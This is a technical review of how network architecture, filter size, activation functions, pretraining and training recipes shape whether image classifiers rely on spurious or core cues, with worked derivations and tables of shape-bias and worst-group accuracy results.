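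The norms differ because the two networks need different amounts of weight to build the same rule. Gradient descent on these networks tends to find weights with a small sum of squares for a given margin, although the loss doesn't penalize large weights. A convolution multiplies each wave in an image by its own factor, so the strength of wave $k$ in the rule is a product, $\hat\beta_k=a_kb_k$, of one number from the filter and one from the final layer. Because $|a_k|^2+|b_k|^2\ge 2|a_kb_k|$, that wave adds at least $2|\hat\beta_k|$ to the sum of squared weights, and the smallest possible sum for the whole rule is $2\|\hat\beta\|_1$. In a two-layer fully connected network, the smallest sum for the same rule is $2\|\beta\|_2$.

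### A worked example with two cues

Suppose that images have 64 pixels and that every training image is

$$x=y\,(s+b),$$

where $y$ is the label, $s$ is a spike of size 1 in one fixed pixel, and $b$ is a uniform brightness of 1/16 in every pixel, which has a norm of 0.5. Both cues predict the label perfectly. A conflict example has its brightness reversed, $x'=y\,(s-b)$.

Let $v=s+b$. For the fully connected network, the smallest $\beta$ that gives a margin of 1 points along $v$, so $\beta=v/\|v\|_2^2$. The squared norm of $v$ is $1+\tfrac{2}{16}+\tfrac14=1.375$, and the margin on a conflict example is

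$$\frac{\langle s+b,\;s-b\rangle}{1.375}=\frac{1-0.25}{1.375}\approx+0.55.$$

For the convolutional network we need the waves in $v$. A single bright pixel contains all 64 waves equally, each with a strength of 1/8, while uniform brightness contributes 0.5 to frequency zero and nothing to the others. Frequency zero therefore has a strength of 0.625, and each of the other 63 has a strength of 0.125. The cheapest way to reach a margin of 1 is to put the whole rule into the strongest wave, with a strength of $1/0.625=1.6$. In terms of pixels this is a weight of 0.2 everywhere, and the margin on a conflict example is

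$$0.2\times 1-64\times 0.2\times\tfrac{1}{16}=0.2-0.8=-0.60.$$

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the spike's pixel | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Weight on each other pixel | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| L2 norm of the rule | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| L1 norm of its Fourier transform | 6.18 | 1.60 |
| Margin on training images | 1 | 1 |
| Margin on conflict examples | +0.55 | −0.60 |

Each network learns the rule that is smaller under its own norm. Both classify every training image correctly, but on images where the two cues conflict, the fully connected network uses the spike and the convolutional network uses the brightness.

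Whether convolution amplifies or offsets the bias in the data depends on which cue defines the label. If the spike is the core cue, the convolutional network misclassifies every conflict example and the fully connected network none, so convolution amplifies the bias. If brightness is the core cue, the correct label on each conflict example is reversed, so both margins change sign and convolution offsets the bias. The networks, training images and learned rules are the same in both cases. Architectures can therefore be ranked from most to least biased only for a given pair of core and spurious cues.

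Architecture matters here because more than one rule fits the training data. A single conflict example in the training set would add the condition $\langle\beta,s-b\rangle\ge1$. Together with the original condition, this implies $\langle\beta,s\rangle\ge1$, so both networks would have to use the spike and would classify all conflict examples correctly. Real conflict examples differ from one another, and a large network can fit each one individually without learning the core cue, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds.

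### Filter size, depth and the limits of the linear case

Filters in real networks are much smaller than the image. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, proved a result for two-layer linear networks with filters of any size, provided there is only one training point. That applies here, since all the training images are the same pattern $v$ up to its sign. Applied to the example, their theorem gives a filter with $K$ equal weights, which simply adds up $K$ neighbouring pixels, and a conflict margin of

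$$\frac{1-K/4}{1+3K/8}.$$

The margin is +0.55 with a one-pixel filter, as in the fully connected network. It falls to zero with a four-pixel filter, −0.29 with a 3 × 3 filter and −0.60 with a filter as large as the image. Adding up neighbouring pixels strengthens the brightness more than the spike because the brightness is present in all of them. Changing the filter size within one architecture family is therefore enough to reverse which cue the network relies on.

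The number of filters matters less. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, proved that for greyscale images, adding filters to a two-layer linear network adds parameters but does not change the minimum weight norm needed to represent any rule. For colour images, adding filters can change this minimum, but only up to a certain number of filters. Depth does not affect the preference of a fully connected linear network with one output. In a convolutional linear network, each extra layer strengthens the preference for rules with few waves, but Gunasekar and colleagues proved only that training reaches a stationary point of the corresponding optimisation problem, which may not be the best solution.

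The convolutional network favours a cue concentrated in few frequencies over one spread across many, whether those few frequencies are low or high. If we replace the uniform brightness with an equally strong checkerboard, the finest pattern the pixels can hold, the two margins are again +0.55 and −0.60. Other structures lead to other preferences. In a linear diagonal network, where each layer only rescales individual pixels, training favours rules that use few pixels, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) also reports. In the example, such a network would put all its weight on the spike's pixel and have a conflict margin of +0.88.

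These results describe where training ends up if it continues forever on data that a linear rule can separate. The original theorems also assume that the loss falls to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. For a single training point, Yun and colleagues replaced these assumptions with a condition on the initial weights. The bigger limitation is that the networks studied have no activation functions. Gunasekar and colleagues expect networks with activation functions, several filters and pooling to have a related but not identical bias.

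### Input directions that a network can learn

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in networks with activation functions. They placed two classes on two concentric circles in a plane within a much higher-dimensional input space, and filled the other dimensions with noise. A sufficiently wide MLP with one hidden layer can learn the circular boundary however the plane is oriented. A much larger ResNet-18 seldom generalised when the plane was chosen at random. It fitted the training examples using noise in other dimensions. It did generalise when both axes of the plane lay along certain input directions.

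A direction in this sense is a pattern of changes to the pixels, such as brightening them all. To find the favoured ones, Movahedi and colleagues measured how strongly an untrained network's output responds to small changes in its input. If $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists the response to each pixel, the matrix

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big],$$

averaged over random initial weights and random inputs, summarises the response to every direction. The average squared response to a small change along a direction $u$ is $u^\top G\,u$. An MLP responds equally to all directions. For ResNet-18 and ViT, the responses differ widely.

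These differences affect what the network learns. Let $S$ be the covariance of the training images, which measures how much they vary in each direction. Movahedi and colleagues proved for two small architectures, and conjectured for others, that $G$ changes roughly in proportion to $GSG$ at the start of training. So if an untrained network barely responds to a direction, early training does little to change its response. Their geometric invariance hypothesis extends this claim to all of training.

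Movahedi and colleagues tested it on photographs by relabelling CIFAR-10 images so that the label depended on a single direction. They trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and ViT to 100% training accuracy on each relabelling. Test accuracy was lower for directions that ranked lower in $GSG$. This result alone does not show that the architecture caused the difference, because a low rank can also mean that the photographs hardly vary in that direction. The researchers also removed the normalisation layers from ResNet-18 and ViT, which made these networks slightly unusual.

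Movahedi and colleagues used artificial data to test how architecture affects the choice between cues. Every example contained a simple cue, which let a straight boundary separate the classes, and a complex one made of two circles. The researchers kept the circles in directions that the architecture favoured and moved the simple cue from favoured to neglected directions. When the simple cue lay in a favoured direction, the networks used it alone and did no better than chance at classifying by the circles. As it moved to neglected directions, the networks relied more and more on the circles. Simplicity bias thus depends on the architecture, because a cue that seems simple can be hard for a particular network to learn.

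Convolution by itself does not create favoured directions in this sense. Movahedi and colleagues proved that an untrained convolutional network without pooling or shortcuts responds equally to all directions, just as an MLP does. Pooling, self-attention and shortcuts can all make the responses unequal. The theorem for linear networks, in which convolution does matter, is compatible with this result because it describes the network at the end of training, while $G$ describes it before training.

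### Cues in a fixed place

Pooling is easiest to understand in a network with one convolutional layer, no activation function and a final average over all positions. If we ignore the edges, the filter applies every weight to every pixel, so all pixels have the same influence. The output then depends only on the total brightness, and the network cannot use the position of a spike. Pixels near the edges have less influence. If a 3 × 3 filter stays within the borders of a 6 × 6 picture, nine of its positions cover a pixel near the centre but only one covers a corner pixel. Movahedi and colleagues found that, for this kind of network, the diagonal entries of $G$ are proportional to this count.

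This matters for a common kind of spurious cue, a mark that always appears in the same place. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes experiments with two artificial cues in CIFAR-10 images. One was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, to imitate a marker in the corner of a radiograph. The other was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class, to imitate lens distortion.

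A fully connected layer has separate weights for each pixel, so it can single out the three corner pixels or match the noise pattern pixel by pixel. A convolutional filter that detects red responds to red objects anywhere, and the final average dilutes the three pixels among 1,024. The noise pattern does not repeat, so no small filter matches it everywhere. From the structure alone, we would expect an MLP to learn either cue more easily than a convolutional network with pooling. This may not hold, because a deep convolutional network can recover some information about position, for instance from the way it pads the borders. If it does, convolution would offset the bias from a hospital's corner marker but would hurt accuracy where position defines the label, such as identifying which lung contains a lesion.

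Architectures also differ in their units' receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. In a convolutional network, receptive fields grow with depth, so an early layer can respond to a patch of rippling water, but the outline of a whole bird requires later layers. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) found little support for the popular explanation that transformers behave differently because distant pixels can influence a ViT's units from the first layer on.

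Park and Kim trained vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-100 with attention confined to windows of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 positions, or covering all 8 × 8. The 5 × 5 windows gave a lower training loss and a lower test error than full attention, so attending over a longer range made the network fit even the training images less well. They conclude that the main benefit of attention is that its weights depend on the content of the image. When they trained a ViT on smaller and smaller subsets of the dataset, both its test error and its training loss rose, which suggests that the ViT had trouble fitting the few images it was given rather than simply memorising them.

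### Smoothing and sharpening

Park and Kim's best-known result is that self-attention is roughly a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and weakens fine ones, while a convolution can act as a high-pass filter, which does the opposite. Self-attention blurs because it averages over patches with weights that are always positive. If the weights are equal, a row of values that alternates between +1 and −1 averages to zero, while a row of equal values stays the same. A convolution can also have negative weights. With the weights (−1, 2, −1), it multiplies the alternating row by four and turns the row of equal values into zeros.

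Convolutions can also blur, so what trained networks do has to be measured. Park and Kim compared the strength of different frequencies at successive layers of networks trained on ImageNet. The ResNet amplified high frequencies. In the ViT, attention almost always weakened them, except in the early layers, where it amplified them. The fully connected layers between the attention layers strengthened them. Park and Kim then added noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies to the images. High-frequency noise did more damage to the ResNet, and low-frequency noise did more damage to the ViT. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) instead removed high frequencies from ImageNet images, and likewise found that convolutional networks depend on them more than ViTs do.

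Researchers disagree about how firmly the architecture fixes this behaviour. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that it is unavoidable, because shortcuts and fully connected layers can only slow the loss of fine detail by amplifying all frequencies equally. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, found that it is not inevitable, even in existing pretrained models, and that it depends on the learned weights that attention applies to the values. In a simple case with a shortcut, a layer's output is the patch plus some multiple of the average of all patches. If the multiple is −0.5, the layer halves whatever all patches have in common and leaves their differences intact, which sharpens the image. Training can therefore counteract the smoothing that the architecture makes likely.

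Shape and texture correspond only loosely to low and high frequencies. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and broad waves on a lake are a texture with low ones. Park and Kim equate shape with low frequencies and texture with high ones, and infer that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture, but it is safer to reason about the frequencies of the actual cues. On Waterbirds, the effect of architecture depends on which cues the networks use, and these can't be inferred from the dataset's name. If networks recognised the background by fine detail such as leaves and ripples, and the bird by its overall form, attention should offset the bias and convolution should amplify it. If they recognised the background by its broad colour, blue or green, and the bird by the pattern of its feathers, the reverse should hold.

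### Activation functions and simple rules

Two networks with identical layers can still favour different cues if their activation functions differ. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for alternatives by making the function learnable. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to improve the network's results on validation images. The inner loop started from new random weights each time, so the learned function could be reused in other networks.

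Teney and colleagues tried this on images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training set, both halves predicted the label. In each of two test sets, only one half predicted it, and the other showed a random class. An MLP with ReLU relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs were informative. The researchers then learned one activation function for each half, using validation images in which only that half was informative. Each function shifted the network toward the intended half. Nothing else in the architecture changed, so gradient descent does not inevitably lead a network to neglect the photographs.

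The networks were still less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on images in which only the photographs were informative. With enough training, they went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the benefit depended on stopping training early. The method also needs validation images that separate the two cues, so someone must already know which cue is spurious. The networks were small MLPs, and Teney and colleagues do not claim to remedy bias.

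On ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search arrived at a smooth variant much like the widely used GELU. Teney and colleagues conclude that ReLU's preference for simple functions is close to ideal for such tasks. But they measured average accuracy, and a preference for simple cues can be close to ideal on average while still reducing accuracy on a rare group if the simple cue is spurious.

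Theory supports the idea that an easy spurious cue can block a harder core cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two core features agree, so neither is informative alone. A third, spurious feature predicts the label directly but imperfectly. Gradient descent on small random batches learns the spurious feature first, and then fails to learn the core cue from a number of examples that would otherwise be enough.

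The strength of this tendency may differ between architecture families. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained MLPs and transformers on bit strings labeled by whether a hidden half of the positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make this cue harder to learn, and wrong labels make it less reliable. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels than the MLPs but did poorly on long strings even with a lot of data, whereas the MLPs improved steadily on long strings as the data grew. If the same holds for images, a transformer would be the better choice when the core cue is simple and the labels are noisy, and an MLP when the core cue is complex.

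Paren's comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and it used a lower learning rate and more regularisation. Paren deliberately left the sizes unmatched because there is no single fair way to match them, and chose sizes at which both networks had difficulty with some tasks. Some of the difference also came from how quickly the networks learned. Within a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could lower the transformer's final accuracy because it had not yet fit them. This effect weakened but did not disappear when Paren lengthened training in proportion to the data.

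Training can also change which cue a network relies on while the architecture stays the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes some robustness to the size of the optimiser's steps. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) accepts that architecture and pretraining matter but proposes that a cue's reliability early in training matters too. On this hypothesis, a network first trained on images whose background does not predict the label may rely less on the background later, even after the background becomes predictive.

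## Cue preferences that the architecture families share

In most experiments where several cues predict the label equally well, the architecture families rely on the same cue. They differ mainly in how exclusively they rely on it.

### Training sets in which every cue works

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses training sets in which each cue predicts the label perfectly. Suppose the cues are colour and shape, with three values each. Of the nine combinations, the training set contains only three, such as red squares (label 1), green ellipses (label 2) and blue triangles (label 3). These lie on the diagonal of a grid with colours as rows and shapes as columns, so the set is called a "diagonal training set". A network can learn the labels from colour, shape or both. The other six combinations are used only in testing, to find out which cue the network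 learned. For example, a network that gives a red triangle label 1 has followed the colour.

With $K$ cues of $L$ values each, let $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ be an image whose cues have the values $i_1$ to $i_K$. The unbiased accuracy for cue $k$ is the network's accuracy over all combinations when that cue alone defines the label:

$$\text{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big].$$

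Scimeca and colleagues proved that a network with an unbiased accuracy of 100% for one cue has an unbiased accuracy of $1/L$ for every other cue, so no network can score 100% for two cues. In the example, a network that follows only colour also gives the label that matches the shape on 3 of the 9 combinations, those on the diagonal.

A plain MLP with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet and a small ViT were each trained ten times with different initial weights. The first dataset, DSprites, shows simple shapes on a black background and had four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) with three values each. All three networks had an unbiased accuracy near 100% for colour. The MLP and the ViT were at 33% for the other three cues, the value the theorem gives for a network that uses only colour. ResNet-20 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

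The second dataset, UTKFace, contains face photographs labelled by ethnicity, gender and age. Scimeca and colleagues reduced each label to two values. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age, though the MLP varied more between runs. No cue dominated as colour had on DSprites. The three cues together also did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on diagonal test images, so the networks probably used an unlabelled feature as well. When Scimeca and colleagues removed the most heavily used cue from either dataset, the order of the remaining cues stayed the same.

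Scimeca and colleagues interpret the preference for ethnicity as a preference for skin colour, but their experiment did not separate skin colour from facial features. Either way, if ethnicity correlates with the label in a face dataset, switching between these three networks is unlikely to stop the classifier from using it.

### Complexity as an explanation

Scimeca and colleagues explain the common order by the complexity of the cues. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work argues that if we choose a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ is bounded roughly by

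$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions then account for far more of the possible weight settings than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity on DSprites by varying the number of channels in ResNet-20 and looking for the smallest version that could fit labels based on that cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet-20 preferred the cues in this same order.

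They also took ResNet-20 networks that already relied on one cue, randomly changed their weights and retrained them. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large changes, while the others gradually switched to colour. However, shape was more stable than scale by this measure, which is the reverse of their order by complexity.

The explanation has several weak points. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so the number of parameters that a ResNet needs is used instead. An MLP or a ViT might need different numbers, and Movahedi and colleagues showed that a cue can be simple for one architecture and hard for another. The bound applies to random weights, but gradient descent does not select weights at random. Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only for DSprites, so they have no measurement to explain the order of cue preference on faces. They also trained the ViT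 with a different optimiser from the other two networks. This makes the agreement on colour more convincing, but differences between the ViT and ResNet-20 may come from the optimiser rather than the architecture.

### Digits joined to photographs

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared much larger networks: six versions of BiT (a ResNet adapted for large-scale pretraining), three of ConvNeXt, two of ViT and two of Swin. In one experiment, they joined handwritten digits to small CIFAR-10 photographs so that, for example, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. After fine-tuning the networks for three epochs, they randomised either the digit or the photograph in the test images. The table shows accuracy in these two tests for eight of the networks, and results from two further tests described below.

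| Network | Digit randomised | Photograph randomised | Background gap | Shape accuracy with conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 48.4% | 100% | 7.0 points | 31.1% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 48.2% | 100% | 5.8 points | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 99.9% | 3.5 points | 30.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 48.8% | 99.7% | 2.9 points | 37.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% | 99.8% | 4.3 points | 30.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.8% | 95.7% | 4.0 points | 47.2% |
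| Swin-B | 48.8% | 99.6% | 4.5 points | 27.0% |
| Swin-L | 48.7% | 99.7% | 4.5 points | 30.1% |

Twelve of the thirteen networks did no better than chance (50%) without a reliable digit and lost almost no accuracy without a reliable photograph. ViT-L/16 differed slightly. The photograph changed a few of its answers, but its accuracy was still close to chance when the digit was random. This difference could be an accident of fine-tuning, since the results include only one value per network and no error range.

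The transformers relied on the digit rather than the photograph, even with self-attention. Pinto and colleagues mapped attention in ViT-B/16 and found that the first layer had no particular focus, while later layers concentrated increasingly on the digit. Their comparison did not include an MLP, but the ReLU network that Teney and colleagues trained on similar images also relied entirely on the digits.

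The digit is so much easier to learn than the photograph that the experiment can hardly distinguish between architectures. Two networks could differ considerably in how readily they learn a hard cue and still both ignore the photograph. Tests on ordinary photographs can show more of these differences.

### Reliance on backgrounds

To measure reliance on backgrounds, Pinto and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds. In one version, each object has a background from another image of the same class, and in the other, from a randomly chosen different class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. A network that did not use backgrounds would have a gap of zero.

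Convolutional networks had both the largest gap, 7.0 points for BiT-R50x1, and the smallest, 2.9 for ConvNeXt-XL. The four transformers had gaps between 4.0 and 4.5. One of the larger BiT networks, BiT-R101x3, matched Swin-L at 4.5. Knowing only that a network is convolutional is therefore little help in predicting how much it relies on backgrounds.

Pinto and colleagues deliberately used each network with its own standard training recipe. Most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the gaps still combine the effects of architecture and recipe. When Pinto and colleagues prepared the test images as recommended for each network, instead of using one common procedure, the ImageNet accuracy of BiT-R152x4 rose from 78.2% to 84.5%, while their conclusions about the other families did not change. Some of BiT's larger background gap may therefore come from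 unsuitable image preparation.

### The claim that transformers prefer shape

The best-known supposed difference between the families is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and transformers by shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised the usual test, known as cue conflict. Its 1,280 images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

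$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}.$$

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found a higher shape bias in four ViTs than in a BiT ResNet-50, after pretraining on the same images. People classify objects mostly by shape, so the ViTs seemed more human by this measure. But the ResNet was closer to humans in which wrong classes it chose. Fine-tuning on blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted images raised the shape bias of both a ViT and the ResNet.

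A larger comparison shows that shape bias varies considerably among transformers. Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, measured a shape bias of 26.2% for ResNet-50, 49.1% and 55.4% for two ViTs, 29.4% to 42.3% for six versions of DeiT, and 25.2% to 40.2% for four of Swin. The smallest Swin relied slightly more on texture than ResNet-50 did. The base DeiT has the same architecture as the base ViT, but its shape bias was about 7 points lower. Patch size also matters. According to *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), ViTs with patches of 32 × 32 pixels recognise the shapes in cue-conflict images better than those with 16 × 16 patches, although they are less accurate on ordinary photographs.

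Pinto and colleagues used the same kind of images but reported plain accuracy for shape, so their percentages are not comparable with these. ViT-L/16 clearly scored highest, at 47.2%, but ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B scored almost the same as each other, and both Swin networks scored below the ConvNeXt of corresponding size. Self-attention alone cannot explain the large ViT's advantage, since all the transformers use it.

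### Disputes over how to measure shape and texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that cue-conflict images favour texture because the texture covers the background as well as the object and retains colour and fragments of outline from its source. Human volunteers chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

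Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted local shape (the parts of an object) by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
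|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Humans | 76% | 98% | 100% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape and lost comparatively little accuracy without texture. When local shape was disrupted, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 34 points more of its accuracy than the basic one. The best of the three transformers kept only 11 points more than the improved ResNet-50, with more than three times as many parameters. The training recipe does not explain every difference, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, despite modern training.

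This test has its own biases. Burgert and colleagues note that shuffling pieces of an image resembles some distortions used in modern training recipes. Vision transformers also tolerate shuffled patches unusually well, so the test may underestimate their use of shape.

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. Compared with classifiers of everyday photographs, the medical classifiers depended more on colour, and the aerial and satellite classifiers depended more on texture. A network's cue preference therefore depends on the images it was trained on, and a result from ImageNet may not hold for X-rays or faces.

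Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image showed. For their own test, they made 6,000 images that each present a single clear cue, and measured how high the correct label ranked among all the labels a network can give. The texture preference of ResNet-50 was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49 on theirs, where 0.5 means no preference. Swin responded to shape more strongly than ViT did on their images, although its preference for shape was weaker than ViT's on the cue-conflict images.

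Other evidence supports the older cue-conflict test. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 43 classifiers on two versions of each photograph, one with its texture smoothed away and the other with its shape broken up. The resulting ranking agreed closely with the cue-conflict ranking (a rank correlation of 0.905), and convolutional networks tended more toward texture than transformers did. But the two tests disagreed about some of the pairs that matter most here. ConvNeXt-L had a higher shape score than ViT-B/16 on the new test (0.563 against 0.528) but a lower one on cue-conflict images (0.348 against 0.455). The new scores are also relative to the average of the networks tested, so adding other networks could move a classifier from one side of 0.5 to the other.

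Reducing or isolating a cue shows whether a network can use what remains. In a photo of a waterbird on land, however, the bird and the background are both visible, and the prediction depends on which one the network relies on more. Cue-conflict images are flawed, but they come closer to this situation. A network that recognises shapes well may still follow texture when the two disagree, so a high score on isolated shapes does not guarantee a small group gap.

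### Changing the cue's reliability during training

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* compares the effects of architecture and training history more directly. The first experiment used images with four shapes and four textures, where shape defined the label and texture usually matched it. After normal training, a small convolutional network correctly classified 89.4% of images whose texture matched the label, but only 5.6% of those whose texture conflicted with it. A small ViT scored 100% and 3.8%. Both networks mostly gave the label associated with the texture.

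Accuracy on conflict examples rose sharply when the training sequence changed. It reached 81.2% for the convolutional network when training began with randomly textured images, and 64.3% for the ViT when training began with images that emphasised the structure of the shapes. Each network could therefore learn the core cue, but the figures are not a fair comparison of how much each architecture benefits, because they come from different sequences. Blurring or otherwise degrading the early images, while leaving texture predictive, helped less.

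An experiment with textured handwritten digits did find a large difference between two architectures. When texture predicted the digit perfectly in early training, a tiny convolutional network ended with 3.2% accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with the digit, and a tiny attention network with 48.0%. When texture matched the digit only a quarter of the time in early training, the accuracies were 63.3% and 95.4%. The attention network was much less susceptible to this texture, but a reliable texture still roughly halved its accuracy. According to the study, such differences should not be generalised into a ranking of architectures, because even raw pixels did well on some of its simpler tests.

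The benefit of early training did not last when the spurious cue became reliable again. On CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 averaged 30.5% on conflict examples after early training with uninformative textures. One epoch on images with predictive textures reduced this to 4.7%, and 48 epochs reduced it to zero.

Predictive textures could also mislead a classifier built on fixed features. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise textured digits from each of ten fixed sets of image features, including raw pixels and features from ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin networks. Average accuracy on conflict examples was 58.9% when texture matched the digit no more often than chance in the training data, and 0.5% when it always matched. The features were the same in both cases, so the linear classifier's training data alone caused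 the drop.

### Thin evidence on MLPs

Researchers have mostly tested plain MLPs on artificial tasks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). On synthetic data with two cues, linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the more available cue and too little on the more predictive one. The preference for more available cues can therefore arise without convolution or attention.

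In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found a related preference in an MLP trained to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one position, and the hard one was whether four other positions contained an odd number of ones. The MLP learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer, so a network may represent a hard cue only weakly even after learning it. The difference shrank but remained when the MLP was trained on the hard feature first. ResNets and transformers generally showed the same pattern, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed it.

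The main evidence on MLP-Mixer comes from the cue-conflict test of Morrison and colleagues, in which two pretrained Mixers had shape biases of 36.9% and 38.6%, above ResNet-50 and within the range of the transformers. Two networks with unmatched training recipes are too few to characterise a family, and all the doubts about cue-conflict images apply to them too. Pinto and colleagues did not include MLPs in their background tests, nor did Heinert and colleagues in their comparison of 43 classifiers. UTKFace provided the only photographs of people in these experiments, and the fully connected network tested on it was a plain MLP, so it is unknown whether a Mixer would also prefer ethnicity to gender and age.

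## Separating architecture from pretraining, model size and training recipe

Comparisons of pretrained networks on "the same data" often use the same images only for fine-tuning. For example, two downloaded networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds share the fine-tuning set $D$, but they usually differ in the pretraining set $P$ or the training recipe $R$ as well as the architecture $A$.

### An architecture effect that changes sign

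Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers and BiT networks on Waterbirds with standard training. Some of the networks came from pretraining on ImageNet-21k and others from pretraining on ordinary ImageNet, also called ImageNet-1k, which has about a tenth as many images. The smallest BiT network, R50x1, has 23.5 million parameters and the small transformer has 21.8 million, so their worst-group accuracies can be compared at nearly equal size:

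| Pretraining set | Small transformer | BiT-R50x1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 85.5% (ViT-S) | 75.1% | +10.4 points |
| ImageNet-1k | 46.7% (DeiT-S) | 63.5% | −16.8 points |

All four networks were fine-tuned on the same bird images. In the top row, self-attention appears to offset some of the bias that a ResNet picks up from Waterbirds, but in the bottom row it appears to amplify that bias. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, at least in the top row, where the standard deviations over three runs were 1.2 and 0.6 points. The difference also reversed on CelebA's grey-hair task, where ViT-S led by 91.5% to 87.7% after ImageNet-21k pretraining and DeiT-S trailed by 87.1% to 90.9% after ImageNet-1k pretraining.

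Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a transformer with little pretraining tends to memorise its training images, while a convolutional network can fall back on its built-in assumptions. This fits the finding of Dosovitskiy and colleagues that a ViT needs more images than a ResNet before it pulls ahead. But the table doesn't isolate the pretraining images. ViT-S and DeiT-S have the same architecture, but DeiT's pretraining also used different data augmentation. Going from the top row to the bottom therefore changes both $P$ and $R$ for the transformer. The difference between the two rows is

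$$(85.5-75.1)-(46.7-63.5)=27.2\ \text{points},$$

and these four numbers can't tell us how much of it comes from the images and how much from the augmentation.

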